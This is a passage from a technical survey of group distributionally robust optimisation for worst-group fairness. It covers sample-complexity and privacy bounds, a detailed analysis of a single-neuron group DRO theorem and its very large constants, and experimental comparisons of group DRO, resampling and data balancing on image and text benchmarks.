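Learning groups together can take more examples than learning them separately. If each answer in the data is wrong with a probability safely below one half, learning a single group takes only about d/ε examples instead of d/ε². Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, proved that learning K groups together still takes about K/ε² examples in this case. The extra examples are needed to certify that a model is nearly optimal for a group. Learning the groups separately takes about Kd/ε examples, which is fewer than K/ε² when ε is below 1/d, or below 0.01 if d = 100.

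### Sampling from the group that is currently worst

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler method without group weights. It keeps a fixed comparison set from each group. At each step it finds the group with the highest loss on its comparison set, draws a fresh example from that group and takes one gradient step. Since the method always picks the worst group, the opponent has no regret on the comparison sets.

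For convex losses, the averaged model's expected worst-group risk exceeds the optimum by at most

WL/√T + 2U

where W is the greatest distance from the starting parameters, L bounds the length of the group risks' gradients, and U now applies to the comparison sets. With WL = 1, 10,000 steps reduce the first term to 0.01. More steps don't reduce the second term, which depends on the smallest comparison set. If that set has 56 people and d = 5, then √(d/n) is about 0.3, and the bound counts it twice. Without a supply of fresh examples, the method can redraw from the training data, but the guarantee then covers only the training loss.

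*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) builds a training set from scratch in a similar way. With enough tuning, its method performed comparably to an earlier strategy by Abernethy and colleagues, which mixed such choices with random ones.

Drawing more examples from groups with larger weights can also help when the dataset is fixed. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao adapted their algorithm to neural networks by filling each batch according to the group weights, instead of drawing equally from each group and reweighting the losses. They used the bird, celebrity and sentence data described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

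| Data | Training | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | standard | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| Celebrities | standard | 41.7% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 66.6% | 70.3% |
| Birds | strong regularisation | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Celebrities | strong regularisation | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Birds | early stopping | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Celebrities | early stopping | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 77.7% | 43.1% |

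Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that resampling consistently beats group DRO and depends less on regularisation. The first claim does not hold in the last row, where resampling is 35 points worse. The second fits the results on photographs well, especially those of celebrities, where standard group DRO failed without strong regularisation or early stopping.

### When a small group has no more data

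Resampling repeats the same people, so it adds no information about a small group. Zhang and colleagues studied what training can achieve when each group has its own limit n_i on the number of samples. The simplest plan takes the same number of samples from every group and stops when the smallest group runs out, which leaves most of the data from large groups unused. Their first alternative draws from each group in proportion to its size, and their second uses batches in which larger groups supply more examples.

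For groups of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 people, the error terms are as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | 10,000 people | 1,000 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional draws | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Larger batches for larger groups | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Each group learned alone | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

No row gives the smallest group an error term below 0.1. The improvements all go to the larger groups.

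These two methods also change the objective. Zhang and colleagues multiply each group's risk by a scale factor before taking the maximum, and the error terms measure the distance from the targets of that rescaled problem. With proportional draws, the factor is the group's size divided by the largest group's size. A risk of 0.5 in the group of 100 then counts as 0.005, so training would give priority to the largest group whenever its risk exceeded 0.005. In the batch method, the rates imply a factor about 5.5 times as large for the largest group as for the smallest. Giving larger groups more weight may be reasonable when the groups are data sources of varying quality, but it defeats the purpose of min-max training when the small group is the one that needs protection.

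### Faster computation on a fixed data set

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALEG, an algorithm that reduces the computation needed to minimise the worst-group training loss. ALEG occasionally computes full gradients and corrects them with one example from every group at each step. If the group risks are convex and the losses are smooth, it takes about K√(n̄ log K)/ε computations, where n̄ is the average group size, compared with about K log K/ε² for standard stochastic methods.

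With 10 groups of 1,000 people and ε = 0.01, ALEG needs about 48,000 computations and the standard method about 230,000. At ε = 0.1, the standard method needs fewer, about 2,300 compared with 4,800. ALEG needs fewer when ε is below √(log K/n̄), which is about 0.05 here. Sampling error in the groups' data is about the same size, so most of ALEG's advantage comes from fitting the training data to a precision finer than the sampling error.

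ALEG doesn't cover losses with kinks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) handles convex losses with kinks, using about N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² gradients for N losses. Yu and colleagues point out that this count leaves out some computationally intensive search steps.

### What privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^α, apart from a small allowance. A smaller α therefore means stronger privacy.

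Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, solve a series of min-max problems, each with penalties that limit how far one record can move the parameters. They add random noise to the parameters after each problem to hide what movement remains. For a model with P parameters and n people in every group, the worst-group risk exceeds the optimum by about

1/√n + √P/(αn)

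The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. With n = 10,000 and α = 1, the privacy error is 0.001 for 100 parameters, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.1 for a million, while the sampling error stays at 0.01. Halving the group size doubles the privacy error but raises the sampling error by only 41%, so privacy adds especially large error when groups are small.

This rate is nearly the best possible for fixed data sets of equal size, but on-demand sampling can do better when there are many groups. With 1,000 groups, 100,000 people in total, 10,000 parameters and α = 1, the formula gives 1.1, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1. A second method by Zhou and Bassily draws groups by weight and lowers this to about 0.13. The best possible rate for private on-demand sampling is unknown. All these results assume convex losses.

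### When a group's own sample is unrepresentative

More examples from a group don't help if they don't represent it. A hospital's records might cover only the older patients in a minority group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, protect against this by assuming only that each group's true distribution is close to its sample. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one distribution's data points must move at least to match the other's.

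Their algorithm moves each training example in the direction that increases its loss minus a penalty of γ times the cost of the change. It then uses these higher losses in the exponential update to the group weights and takes a gradient step on w. They tested it with a small neural network and report advantages over standard group DRO.

In principle, a group with a less reliable sample could get a wider margin, but the algorithm uses the same γ for every group. Suppose the loss is squared error and the penalty for changing a value is γ times the square of the change, with γ = 5. For someone with the value 1 and a prediction of 0, the worst change moves the value to 1.25. The loss rises to 1.56 and the penalty is 0.31, so the net loss is 1.25 instead of 1. Everyone's net loss rises by the same 25%, so the worst group and the min-max model stay the same. Other losses can give different results,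 but a group gets no extra protection just for having little data.

### Which steps survive without convexity?

| Step in the proofs | Requires convex losses? |
|---|---|
| Training losses are close to true risks for every model | no |
| The opponent's regret is small | no |
| The learner's regret is small | yes |
| The averaged model does as well as the run's average | yes |

Uniform convergence depends on the class of models and the number of samples, not on whether the loss is convex. The bound may still be useless for a large network. If a network can produce every pattern of answers for the 56 waterbirds photographed against land, then the VC dimension d is at least 56 and √(d/n) is at least 1.

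The opponent's regret bound also holds, because the score is linear in the group weights for any loss, but the learner's bound fails. In the two-group example with the loss that levels off, small gradient steps can stop at the local minimum described earlier, where the weighted risk is 0.39 above the lowest possible. If the group weights then stay the same, every further round adds 0.39 to the learner's regret, so its average regret never approaches zero. In general, gradient methods for nonconvex losses guarantee only a stationary point, at the rates given earlier.

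The sample bound of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao for finite classes doesn't require convexity. A network with a million parameters stored in 16 bits each belongs to a class of 2^16,000,000 models, whose natural logarithm is about 11 million. At ε = 0.1, about 1.1 billion examples would be enough, ignoring constant factors. But the learner in their algorithm keeps a separate probability for every model in the class, and no computer could store that many.

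## When can training come provably close to the best worst-group risk?

Most guarantees so far either require a convex loss or ensure only that training reaches a stationary point, where the worst-group risk may still be high. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* proves a stronger guarantee for a single neuron, a simple nonconvex model. Training with extrapolated group weights brings the neuron's parameters close enough to the best ones that its worst-group risk is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. But the factor implied by the paper's constants is about a trillion, so the proof is more useful than the bound.

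### One neuron and several groups

A neuron multiplies each of a person's d inputs by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation. Its prediction is σ(w·x), where w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. With the ReLU activation, the prediction is w·x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is squared error, so the group risk is

R_i(w) = expected value of (σ(w·x) − y)² in group i

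where y is the true answer, or label. Training also limits the length of w to at most W.

The theorem allows arbitrary label noise, meaning that it assumes nothing about how the labels depend on the inputs. Someone may have changed some of them on purpose, or the true relationship may look nothing like a neuron. Since no neuron may fit such data well, the theorem compares the trained neuron with the best available one. Let w* be the parameters with the lowest worst-group risk, and let OPT_m be that risk:

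OPT_m = Φ(w*) = max { R_1(w*), …, R_K(w*) }

The paper also allows a penalty of strength ν on uneven group weights. Then w* minimises the penalised objective, but OPT_m is still the ordinary worst-group risk at w*. In the rest of this section, ν = 0 unless a penalty is mentioned.

### Why is this hard even with one group?

If a neuron generated the labels without noise, efficient methods can recover it under mild conditions. Arbitrary labels make the problem much harder. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier proofs that, with no assumptions about the inputs, even getting within a constant factor of the lowest squared error is NP-hard. It also cites a related result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can achieve a constant factor even if it may output a model other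 than a neuron.

Assuming well-behaved inputs helps only partly. Even when the inputs follow a normal distribution, getting within ε of the lowest error takes time d^poly(1/ε), where d is the input dimension, so the exponent grows as ε shrinks. If the exponent were 1/ε, then d = 100 and ε = 0.1 would require 10²⁰ operations. An efficient method therefore has to aim for a risk of C × OPT_m + ε, for some factor C above 1.

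### Stationary points that are no use

Gradient training can stop at a bad neuron even when another ReLU neuron fits everyone's label exactly. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, constructed such an example, in which each person has exactly one nonzero input. Each input's nonzero value is either always 1 or always −1.

Suppose training starts from independently drawn random parameters. For each input, Yehudai and Shamir chose the sign so that the starting neuron has at least a 1/2 probability of predicting 0 for everyone with that input. If it does, the ReLU is flat for those people, so their data give a zero gradient for the parameter for that input. No other person's data affects that parameter, so training never changes it.

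With high probability, at least a quarter of the parameters are stuck in this way. The loss then never falls below a quarter of the loss of a model that always predicts 0, even though a perfect neuron exists. The paper states that the chance of avoiding this is at most exp(−d/4), but the inequality it uses gives only exp(−d/8), which is still less than one in 100,000 with 100 inputs.

Training in this example converges to a point where the gradient is zero, and that point would pass any test of stationarity. Even a fast rate of convergence to stationary points therefore gives no guarantee about a neuron's risk.

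Yehudai and Shamir also showed that gradient descent from a small random start finds the right neuron with probability close to 1/2 if the inputs are spread out enough in every direction near zero and the labels are noiseless. For ReLU and inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, the probability is close to 1. The group DRO theorem also assumes conditions on how the inputs are spread.

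### What the theorem assumes

The activation must be convex and nondecreasing, with σ(0) = 0. Its slope must be at most β everywhere and at least α > 0 for positive inputs. ReLU meets these conditions with α = β = 1. A sigmoid doesn't, because it flattens out for large inputs. Some restriction is necessary because, as Yehudai and Shamir explain, with a periodic activation and normally distributed inputs, the gradient is almost the same whichever neuron generated the labels.

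The inputs must not have heavy tails. In every group, for every direction u of length 1 and every r ≥ 1,

probability that |u·x| ≥ r is at most exp(−r/B)

The most restrictive assumption is the margin condition. For every group and every nonzero w, it requires that

E_i[ x xᵀ · 1{w·x ≥ γ‖w‖} ] ⪰ ζI

Here 1{…} is 1 for people who satisfy the inequality and 0 for everyone else, and γ and ζ are constants between 0 and 1. Whatever the parameters are, each group must contain enough people for whom the neuron is clearly active, and their inputs must be spread in every direction. Specifically, if we square the component of x in any direction, replace it with zero for people for whom the neuron is not clearly active, and average over the group, the result must be at least ζ. In Yehudai and Shamir's example, some parameters make the neuron inactive for everyone, so the condition fails.

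Normal distributions satisfy the margin condition, as do inputs drawn evenly from −1, 0 and 1, but many ordinary datasets don't. For example, if all inputs are nonnegative, like ages or pixel brightness, a w with only negative entries never activates the neuron. Subtracting the average from each input can fix this. However, the condition always fails if an input is the same for everyone in a group, so the inputs can't include group membership or the constant 1 that usually gives a neuron its intercept.

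### The algorithm

The algorithm doesn't use the exact gradient of the squared loss. That gradient includes the slope of the activation, which is zero wherever a ReLU is inactive. The algorithm replaces this slope with its upper limit β, which gives a surrogate gradient for each group:

g_i = 2β × E_i[(σ(w·x) − y)x]

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input, which is equally often 1 and −1, and the label is 1 when the input is 1 and 0 when it is −1. The best parameter is w = 1. For negative w, the loss is (1 + w²)/2 and its gradient is w, so training moves w towards 0. As w approaches 0 from below, the gradient vanishes, but the loss only falls to 0.5. The surrogate gradient is w − 1 for every w, so a step against it always moves w towards 1.

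Training starts with w = 0 and equal group weights. Let a be the current step size and A the sum of all step sizes so far, including a. Each round has four steps:

1. Extrapolate the group weights: λ̃ = λ + (previous a / a)(λ − previous λ).
2. Compute the surrogate gradient g_i for every group, using all of its training data.
3. Move w by −a/(1 + cA/2) times the weighted sum of the g_i, with weights λ̃, and shorten w if its length exceeds W.
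4. Compute every group's risk at the new w, multiply its weight λ_i by exp(aR_i/ν_0), and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

The constant c comes from the proof, and ν_0 = ε/(4K). Step 4 is the exponential update from standard group DRO. It applies when the algorithm measures changes in the weights by the KL divergence. The theorem also covers a version that uses the χ² divergence, a measure based on squared differences.

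The paper extrapolates the weights rather than the parameters for the practical reasons given earlier. Its language-model experiment tested the weight update, not this whole algorithm.

### What the theorem guarantees

After about √K/ε rounds, the final parameters ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C_3(√OPT_m + √ε), where C_3 = 31β√B/c

with high probability. A penalty on the weights reduces the number of rounds to about log(1/ε)/√ν when that is smaller. The training data must contain about Kd/ε² examples in total, split equally between the groups, and this number also grows like W⁴. These counts leave out constants and logarithms.

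The guarantee is for the last model, which matters because averaging the parameters of a nonconvex model can ruin it.

The paper converts closeness in parameters into a bound on the loss over one particular mixture of the groups, the one that is worst for w*. The same calculation works for each group separately:

R_i(ŵ) ≤ 2R_i(w*) + 2β² E_i[((ŵ − w*)·x)²] ≤ 2 OPT_m + 10Bβ²‖ŵ − w*‖²

The first inequality holds because changing w·x by some amount changes the prediction by at most β times that amount. The second uses the paper's bound of 5B on the mean square of the inputs in any direction. Since the right-hand side is the same for every group, it also bounds Φ(ŵ). A low average over the mixture could still leave a high risk in a group with little weight.

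### Sharpness: predictions reveal the parameters

The proof follows a quantity called the gap. Write L(w, λ) for the weighted risk, and let λ* be the group weights that are worst for w*. In round t,

gap = L(w_t, λ*) − L(w*, λ_t)

This gap is never negative in a convex problem with a min-max solution, but it can be negative for a nonconvex loss. In the two-group example with the loss that levels off, the solution w = 0 is a local maximum of the equally weighted risk, so moving away from it makes the gap negative.

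For the neuron, the margin and tail conditions limit how negative the gap can be. They imply a property called sharpness:

E_i[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))²] ≥ c‖w − w*‖²

Two neurons whose parameters are far apart must therefore make noticeably different predictions in every group. If w* fits the labels well, a neuron with very different predictions can't also fit them well. Comparing the squared errors of the two neurons gives

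gap ≥ (c/2)‖w_t − w*‖² − (12β²B/c) OPT_m

So if the gap is small, w_t is close to w*, up to an error proportional to OPT_m. This step uses the training data rather than the full population, so the paper first shows that sharpness also holds on large enough samples, with a slightly smaller constant.

### Linearisation: a substitute for convexity

The next step is to show that the gap becomes small. For a convex risk, the tangent at the current model gives a lower bound on the risk at w*. A neuron's risk isn't convex, but the paper proves a similar bound with the surrogate gradient:

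R_i(w*) ≥ R_i(w_t) + g_i·(w* − w_t) + (3c/4)‖w* − w_t‖² − (24β²B/c) OPT_m

Without the last term, this would be the usual inequality for a strongly convex function, meaning a function that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount.

The proof uses the activation's convexity, taking the tangent at w_t·x for people whose label the current neuron w_t overpredicts and at w*·x for people whose label it underpredicts. It then replaces the activation's slope with β. Because the activation never decreases, part of the resulting error has a helpful sign, and the proof can drop it. The rest is at most proportional to how badly w* fits each person's label, so the final error depends on OPT_m.

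The one-input example shows why the surrogate is necessary. Just below w = 0, the risk is 0.5 and the true gradient is almost zero, so the tangent gives a risk of about 0.5 at w = 1, where the actual risk is 0. The surrogate gradient is −1, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a valid lower bound on the risk at w = 1.

### How the errors cancel

As described earlier, the proof applies this bound with the true group weights before it brings in the extrapolated ones. The difference between the new weights and the extrapolated ones, multiplied by the step size a, is

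a(λ_t − λ_{t−1}) − previous a × (λ_{t−1} − λ_{t−2})

The second part is the first part from the previous round, so most of these terms cancel in pairs when the proof adds up all the rounds, and only the final one remains. This is why the algorithm multiplies the last change in the weights by the ratio of the step sizes.

The terms don't cancel exactly because each also depends on the current parameters and surrogate gradients, which change between rounds. But both updates penalise large moves, and with small enough step sizes these penalties are larger than the leftover errors.

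Combining the two bounds on the gap gives, after n rounds,

(1 + cA_n/2)/4 × ‖w_n − w*‖² ≤ D_0 + (120β²B/c) A_n (OPT_m + ε)

where A_n is the sum of the step sizes and D_0 depends on the starting point. Dividing by A_n makes the influence of the starting point shrink towards zero as training continues. The OPT_m term doesn't shrink, so more training can't remove it.

Sharpness is guaranteed only while w is at most three times as long as w*. The proof shows by induction that training stays inside this region, provided OPT_m is small compared with ‖w*‖². If OPT_m is not small, w = 0 is close enough to w* to satisfy the theorem. The complete method therefore compares the trained neuron with w = 0 on the training data and returns the one with the lower risk.

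### The earlier theorem for individual examples

Li and colleagues had proved a similar theorem in 2024, with the same surrogate gradient and the same kind of gap. Their opponent reweights individual examples instead of groups, with a χ² penalty of strength ν on the reweighting.

| | Li and colleagues | *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* |
|---|---|---|
| What the opponent reweights | individual examples | K known groups |
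| What the algorithm extrapolates | the gradient for w | the group weights |
| Penalty | χ², above a minimum strength | χ² or KL, or none |
| Extra condition on the loss | bounded mean of the squared loss at w* | none |
| Margin condition | only at w*, on the worst-case distribution | every w, in every group |

The earlier theorem requires a large penalty. With α, β, B, γ and ζ all equal to 1, ν must be at least about 150,000 times the root mean square of the loss at w*. Under a χ² penalty, the opponent multiplies an example's weight by 1 + (loss − average loss)/(2ν). An example whose loss is 100 times that root mean square would gain only about 0.03% in weight. The theorem therefore protects only against very small shifts unless some neuron fits the data almost perfectly.

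The newer theorem needs no penalty, so it covers the full min-max objective, in which one group can receive all the weight. But it requires the margin condition to hold for every w. The earlier condition only has to hold at w*, so it can allow a neuron with an intercept.

The newer theorem also has a weaker benchmark when there is a penalty. Its benchmark, OPT_m, is the loss of w* on its worst group, while Li and colleagues use the loss of w* on the worst-case distribution. OPT_m can be much higher if the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal. The paper leaves closing this gap as an open problem.

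### How large is the constant factor?

Combining the bound on ‖ŵ − w*‖ with the bound on each group's risk gives

Φ(ŵ) ≤ (2 + 20Bβ²C_3²) OPT_m + 20Bβ²C_3² ε

The paper calls the factor in front of OPT_m an absolute constant because it doesn't depend on the number of inputs or groups. Its size depends mainly on the sharpness constant:

c_0 = γζα / (6B log(20B/ζ²)) and c = c_0²/(24B)

Setting α, β, B, γ and ζ to 1 gives c_0 ≈ 0.056, c ≈ 0.00013 and C_3 ≈ 240,000. The factor is then about 1.2 × 10¹².

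No distribution satisfies the conditions with B = γ = ζ = 1. When B = 1, the tail condition limits the mean square contributed by inputs of size 1 or more to 1.84 in any direction, but γ = ζ = 1 would require at least 2. For ReLU and standard normal inputs, γ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.27 are suitable.

| Case, with α = β = B = 1 | c | Factor on OPT_m |
|---|---|---|
| γ = ζ = 1 | 0.00013 | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| Normal inputs, c from the paper's formula | 0.000001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
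| Normal inputs, exact c for ReLU | 0.25 | 3 × 10⁵ |

The last row shows that most of the factor comes from a loose estimate of sharpness. Even so, a factor of 300,000 would turn an OPT_m of 0.01 into a bound of 3,000. According to the paper, the constants were not optimised.

The factor grows quickly when B is above 1, and the formulas may be too optimistic there. Li and colleagues bound the tail by exp(−Br), so a larger B means lighter tails. The newer paper uses exp(−r/B), so a larger B means heavier tails, but it keeps the same limit of 5B on the mean square. The two bounds agree at B = 1. At B = 3, the newer bound allows a mean square of about 18, above the limit of 15.

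The step sizes are also far from practical. In the first row of the table, the step on w is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times the surrogate gradient. Training would need at least 7 × 10¹¹ passes over the data before the guaranteed distance from w* fell below the starting distance. The √K/ε rate doesn't show this because it leaves out the constants.

### Would ordinary training have the same kind of guarantee?

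A constant-factor guarantee is a weak standard for fairness, even when the factor is small. In the first two-group example, with squared loss, fitting group A perfectly and ignoring group B gives w = 1. This model's worst-group risk is 4, only four times the min-max value of 1.

A similar result holds for the neuron. Suppose the activation is ReLU and, in every group, x and −x are equally likely and the inputs have a mean square of 1 in every direction. Let w_A be the neuron with the lowest risk on group A alone.

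Both w_A and w* have a risk of at most OPT_m in group A, so their predictions there differ by at most 2√OPT_m in root mean square. Sharpness holds with c = 1/4, so ‖w_A − w*‖ is at most 4√OPT_m. In any other group, the root-mean-square error of w_A is at most √OPT_m + 4√OPT_m = 5√OPT_m, so its risk is at most 25 × OPT_m.

A neuron fitted to only one group therefore has a much better proven factor than the one listed in the table for group DRO. The same calculation applies to the neuron with the lowest average risk across all groups. Finding either neuron exactly is hard, but Li and colleagues report that, under similar conditions, efficient methods come within a constant factor of the lowest risk on a single distribution. Running such a method on equal shares of data from each group would also give a constant-factor guarantee for every group, without group weights.

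The margin condition makes this possible by ensuring that each group's data contains enough information to identify the parameters. If one neuron fits all the groups fairly well, each group's own best neuron must then be close to it. When OPT_m = 0, the same neuron fits every group perfectly, so the groups do not conflict. The theorem is most informative when OPT_m is tiny, which is also when min-max training is least needed.

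To show an advantage for group weights, a theorem would have to prove a factor that ordinary training can't achieve. The hardness results rule out a factor of exactly 1 with arbitrarily small ε in polynomial time, but they don't rule out a factor far below the current one.

### Does the sample count match the convex case?

The paper states that its total of Kd/ε² examples matches the best known rate for convex group DRO, up to logarithms, but this is true only for some ways of collecting data. The best convex methods choose which group to sample as they run. Their rate, given in the previous section, is (G²D² + K)/ε². If each of the d inputs has a mean square of about 1, G² grows in proportion to d, so this rate is about (d + K)/ε². With many groups, that is far below Kd/ε².

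The match holds for methods that take the same number of examples from every group, such as the first method of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. The neuron theorem uses a fixed dataset with equally many examples from each group, so it is reasonable to compare it with these methods.

In the convex results, the accuracy ε is the distance from the lowest possible worst-group risk, but in the neuron theorem it is an error in the squared distance between parameters, on top of the error from OPT_m. The bound on the risk multiplies this ε by about 10¹², so for an added risk of 0.1, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹³. With 100 inputs and 10 groups, Kd/ε² would then be about 10²⁹ examples.

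### What would a larger network require?

The proof uses two properties of a neuron that a network with several neurons generally lacks. One is sharpness around a single solution. A larger network can make identical predictions with very different parameters, so a proof for it would have to measure the distance to the whole set of equivalent solutions, or compare predictions instead of parameters.

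The other property is the linearisation bound. For a larger network, someone would have to find an update direction g_i for each group such that

R_i(w*) ≥ R_i(w) + g_i·(w* − w) − a small error

holds for every group with the same w*, at every model that training visits. If different groups' bounds pointed to different equivalent solutions, the proof couldn't combine them using the group weights. The surrogate gradient works for one neuron because the prediction is a convex, nondecreasing function of w·x. In a network that adds some hidden neurons and subtracts others, the prediction is no longer convex in this way, and replacing every slope with its upper limit could send the update in the wrong direction.

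The error would also have to stay small compared with the differences between groups, or the guarantee would again fail to separate min-max training from ordinary training. Training a larger network would still require assumptions about the inputs. If the network's class includes single neurons, coming within a constant factor of the best network also means coming within that factor of the best neuron, which the hardness results rule out for general inputs.

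## Does a lower worst-group training loss help the worst-off group in practice?

None of the theorems so far shows that min-max training of a large network helps the worst-off group more than ordinary training does, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Group DRO has helped most where an irrelevant feature of the data misleads the model and something keeps the model from memorising its training examples. It has rarely helped on patient records, and in speech recognition it has often made the model perform even worse on its worst language.

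### Why regularisation matters

Sagawa and colleagues chose three datasets in which an irrelevant feature is correlated with the right answer. In the bird photographs, they placed 95% of waterbirds against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the celebrity photographs, blond hair is far more common among women. In MultiNLI, a sentence containing a word such as "never" is more likely to be a contradiction. Each group combines one answer with one value of the feature, which gives four groups in each set of photographs and six in MultiNLI. All examples in a group therefore have the same right answer, whereas examples in a demographic group such as "men" can have different ones.

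The table gives accuracy in the worst group, on the training data and on new examples.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, new | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Celebrities | standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Birds | strong | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
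| Celebrities | strong | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Birds | early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods fit almost every training example, including those in the worst group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the group weights make almost no difference.

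A network can reach this point without learning anything useful about a small group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial example in which a network trained in the ordinary way used a misleading feature to fit the large groups and memorised random noise to fit the small ones. The noise differs in new examples, so the network does badly on new examples from the small groups.

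Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation in two ways. Strong regularisation raised the penalty on large parameters to 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual size, and early stopping ended training after one pass through the photographs instead of 50 or 300. The network could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which groups it fitted badly. Ordinary training left the worst group with low accuracy, while group DRO kept that group's training accuracy fairly high, and most of this accuracy carried over to new examples.

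Comparing the two methods within a row exaggerates the benefit, because strong regularisation and early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the photographs. For birds, it is fairer to compare the best ordinary result, 60.0%, with the best group DRO result, 86.0%. With early stopping, average accuracy was up to three points lower for group DRO than for ordinary training.

Even with strong regularisation, the smallest group of birds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_i to each group's training loss, where n_i is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, so training gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on birds and from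 86.7% to 87.8% on celebrities. With C = 4, the correction was too large, and small groups did better while large ones did worse.

Choosing C and the other settings requires a validation set with group labels. In the bird validation set, each kind of bird was split equally between the two backgrounds. If its 1,199 photographs had followed the training proportions, only about 14 would have shown waterbirds on land, and classifying one of those differently would have changed that group's accuracy by about seven points.

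### Does simple group balancing do as well?

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two ways of balancing groups: drawing equally often from each group, and discarding data until every group is the size of the smallest. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

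| Data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averages 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO. Discarding is also about seven times faster, because it keeps only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs.

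In the earlier comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training reached 63.7% on birds and 47.8% on celebrities, so group DRO led by 28 and 41 points. With more thorough tuning, the leads shrank to about 2 and 7 points. Much of the apparent benefit of min-max training on photographs therefore came from choosing settings that suited the worst group.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because negation words appear in only a small share of the sentences. The model still has to learn a lot from the rest, so discarding most of the data hurts it more than removing the misleading pattern helps. Group DRO can adjust the weights without discarding any examples.

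Group labels mattered most for choosing settings on the validation set. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points to 65.6%, well below that of ordinary training with settings chosen using group labels. Without strong regularisation or early stopping, it fell by 10.3 points, compared with only 1.5 points for the method that discards data.

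*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a partial theoretical explanation. It proves that discarding data to equalise the groups can lower the worst group's error for a linear classifier when the data has heavy tails.

In the largest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 methods and 12 datasets. Their main results assume no group labels, even for validation, so group DRO has to use the classes as its groups. It raised average worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 64.5%, but most of that gain came from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. On the other 11 datasets, the average gain was 2 points, and accuracy fell on five. Group DRO did considerably better when it had group labels for training.

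The gains depended on what was wrong with the data. Existing methods helped when a feature was misleading or one label was rare. They did little when some kinds of people or objects were scarce, and nothing when a group was missing from the training data. A common worry is that some demographic groups are scarce in the data, so results on image benchmarks of birds and blond hair may be a poor guide to fairness.

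Yang and colleagues also found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given answer that are right. Suppose the groups are 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones. A model that detects 42 of the ill patients and raises 45 false alarms has a worst-group accuracy of 42%, and 48% of its positive predictions are right. A model that detects 75 and raises 225 false alarms has a worst-group accuracy of 75%, but only 25% of its positive predictions are right. Which model is better for patients depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

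More recent work hasn't settled which method is best. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies an alternative that takes less compute, refitting only the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy on the bird and celebrity photographs varied widely depending on whether the data were balanced by discarding, repeating or reweighting examples, but average accuracy barely changed. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where most training sets had only 800 examples, group DRO generally corrected models better than last-layer retraining, but it used all the training data while last-layer retraining used a small subset.

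### Patients grouped by race, sex and age

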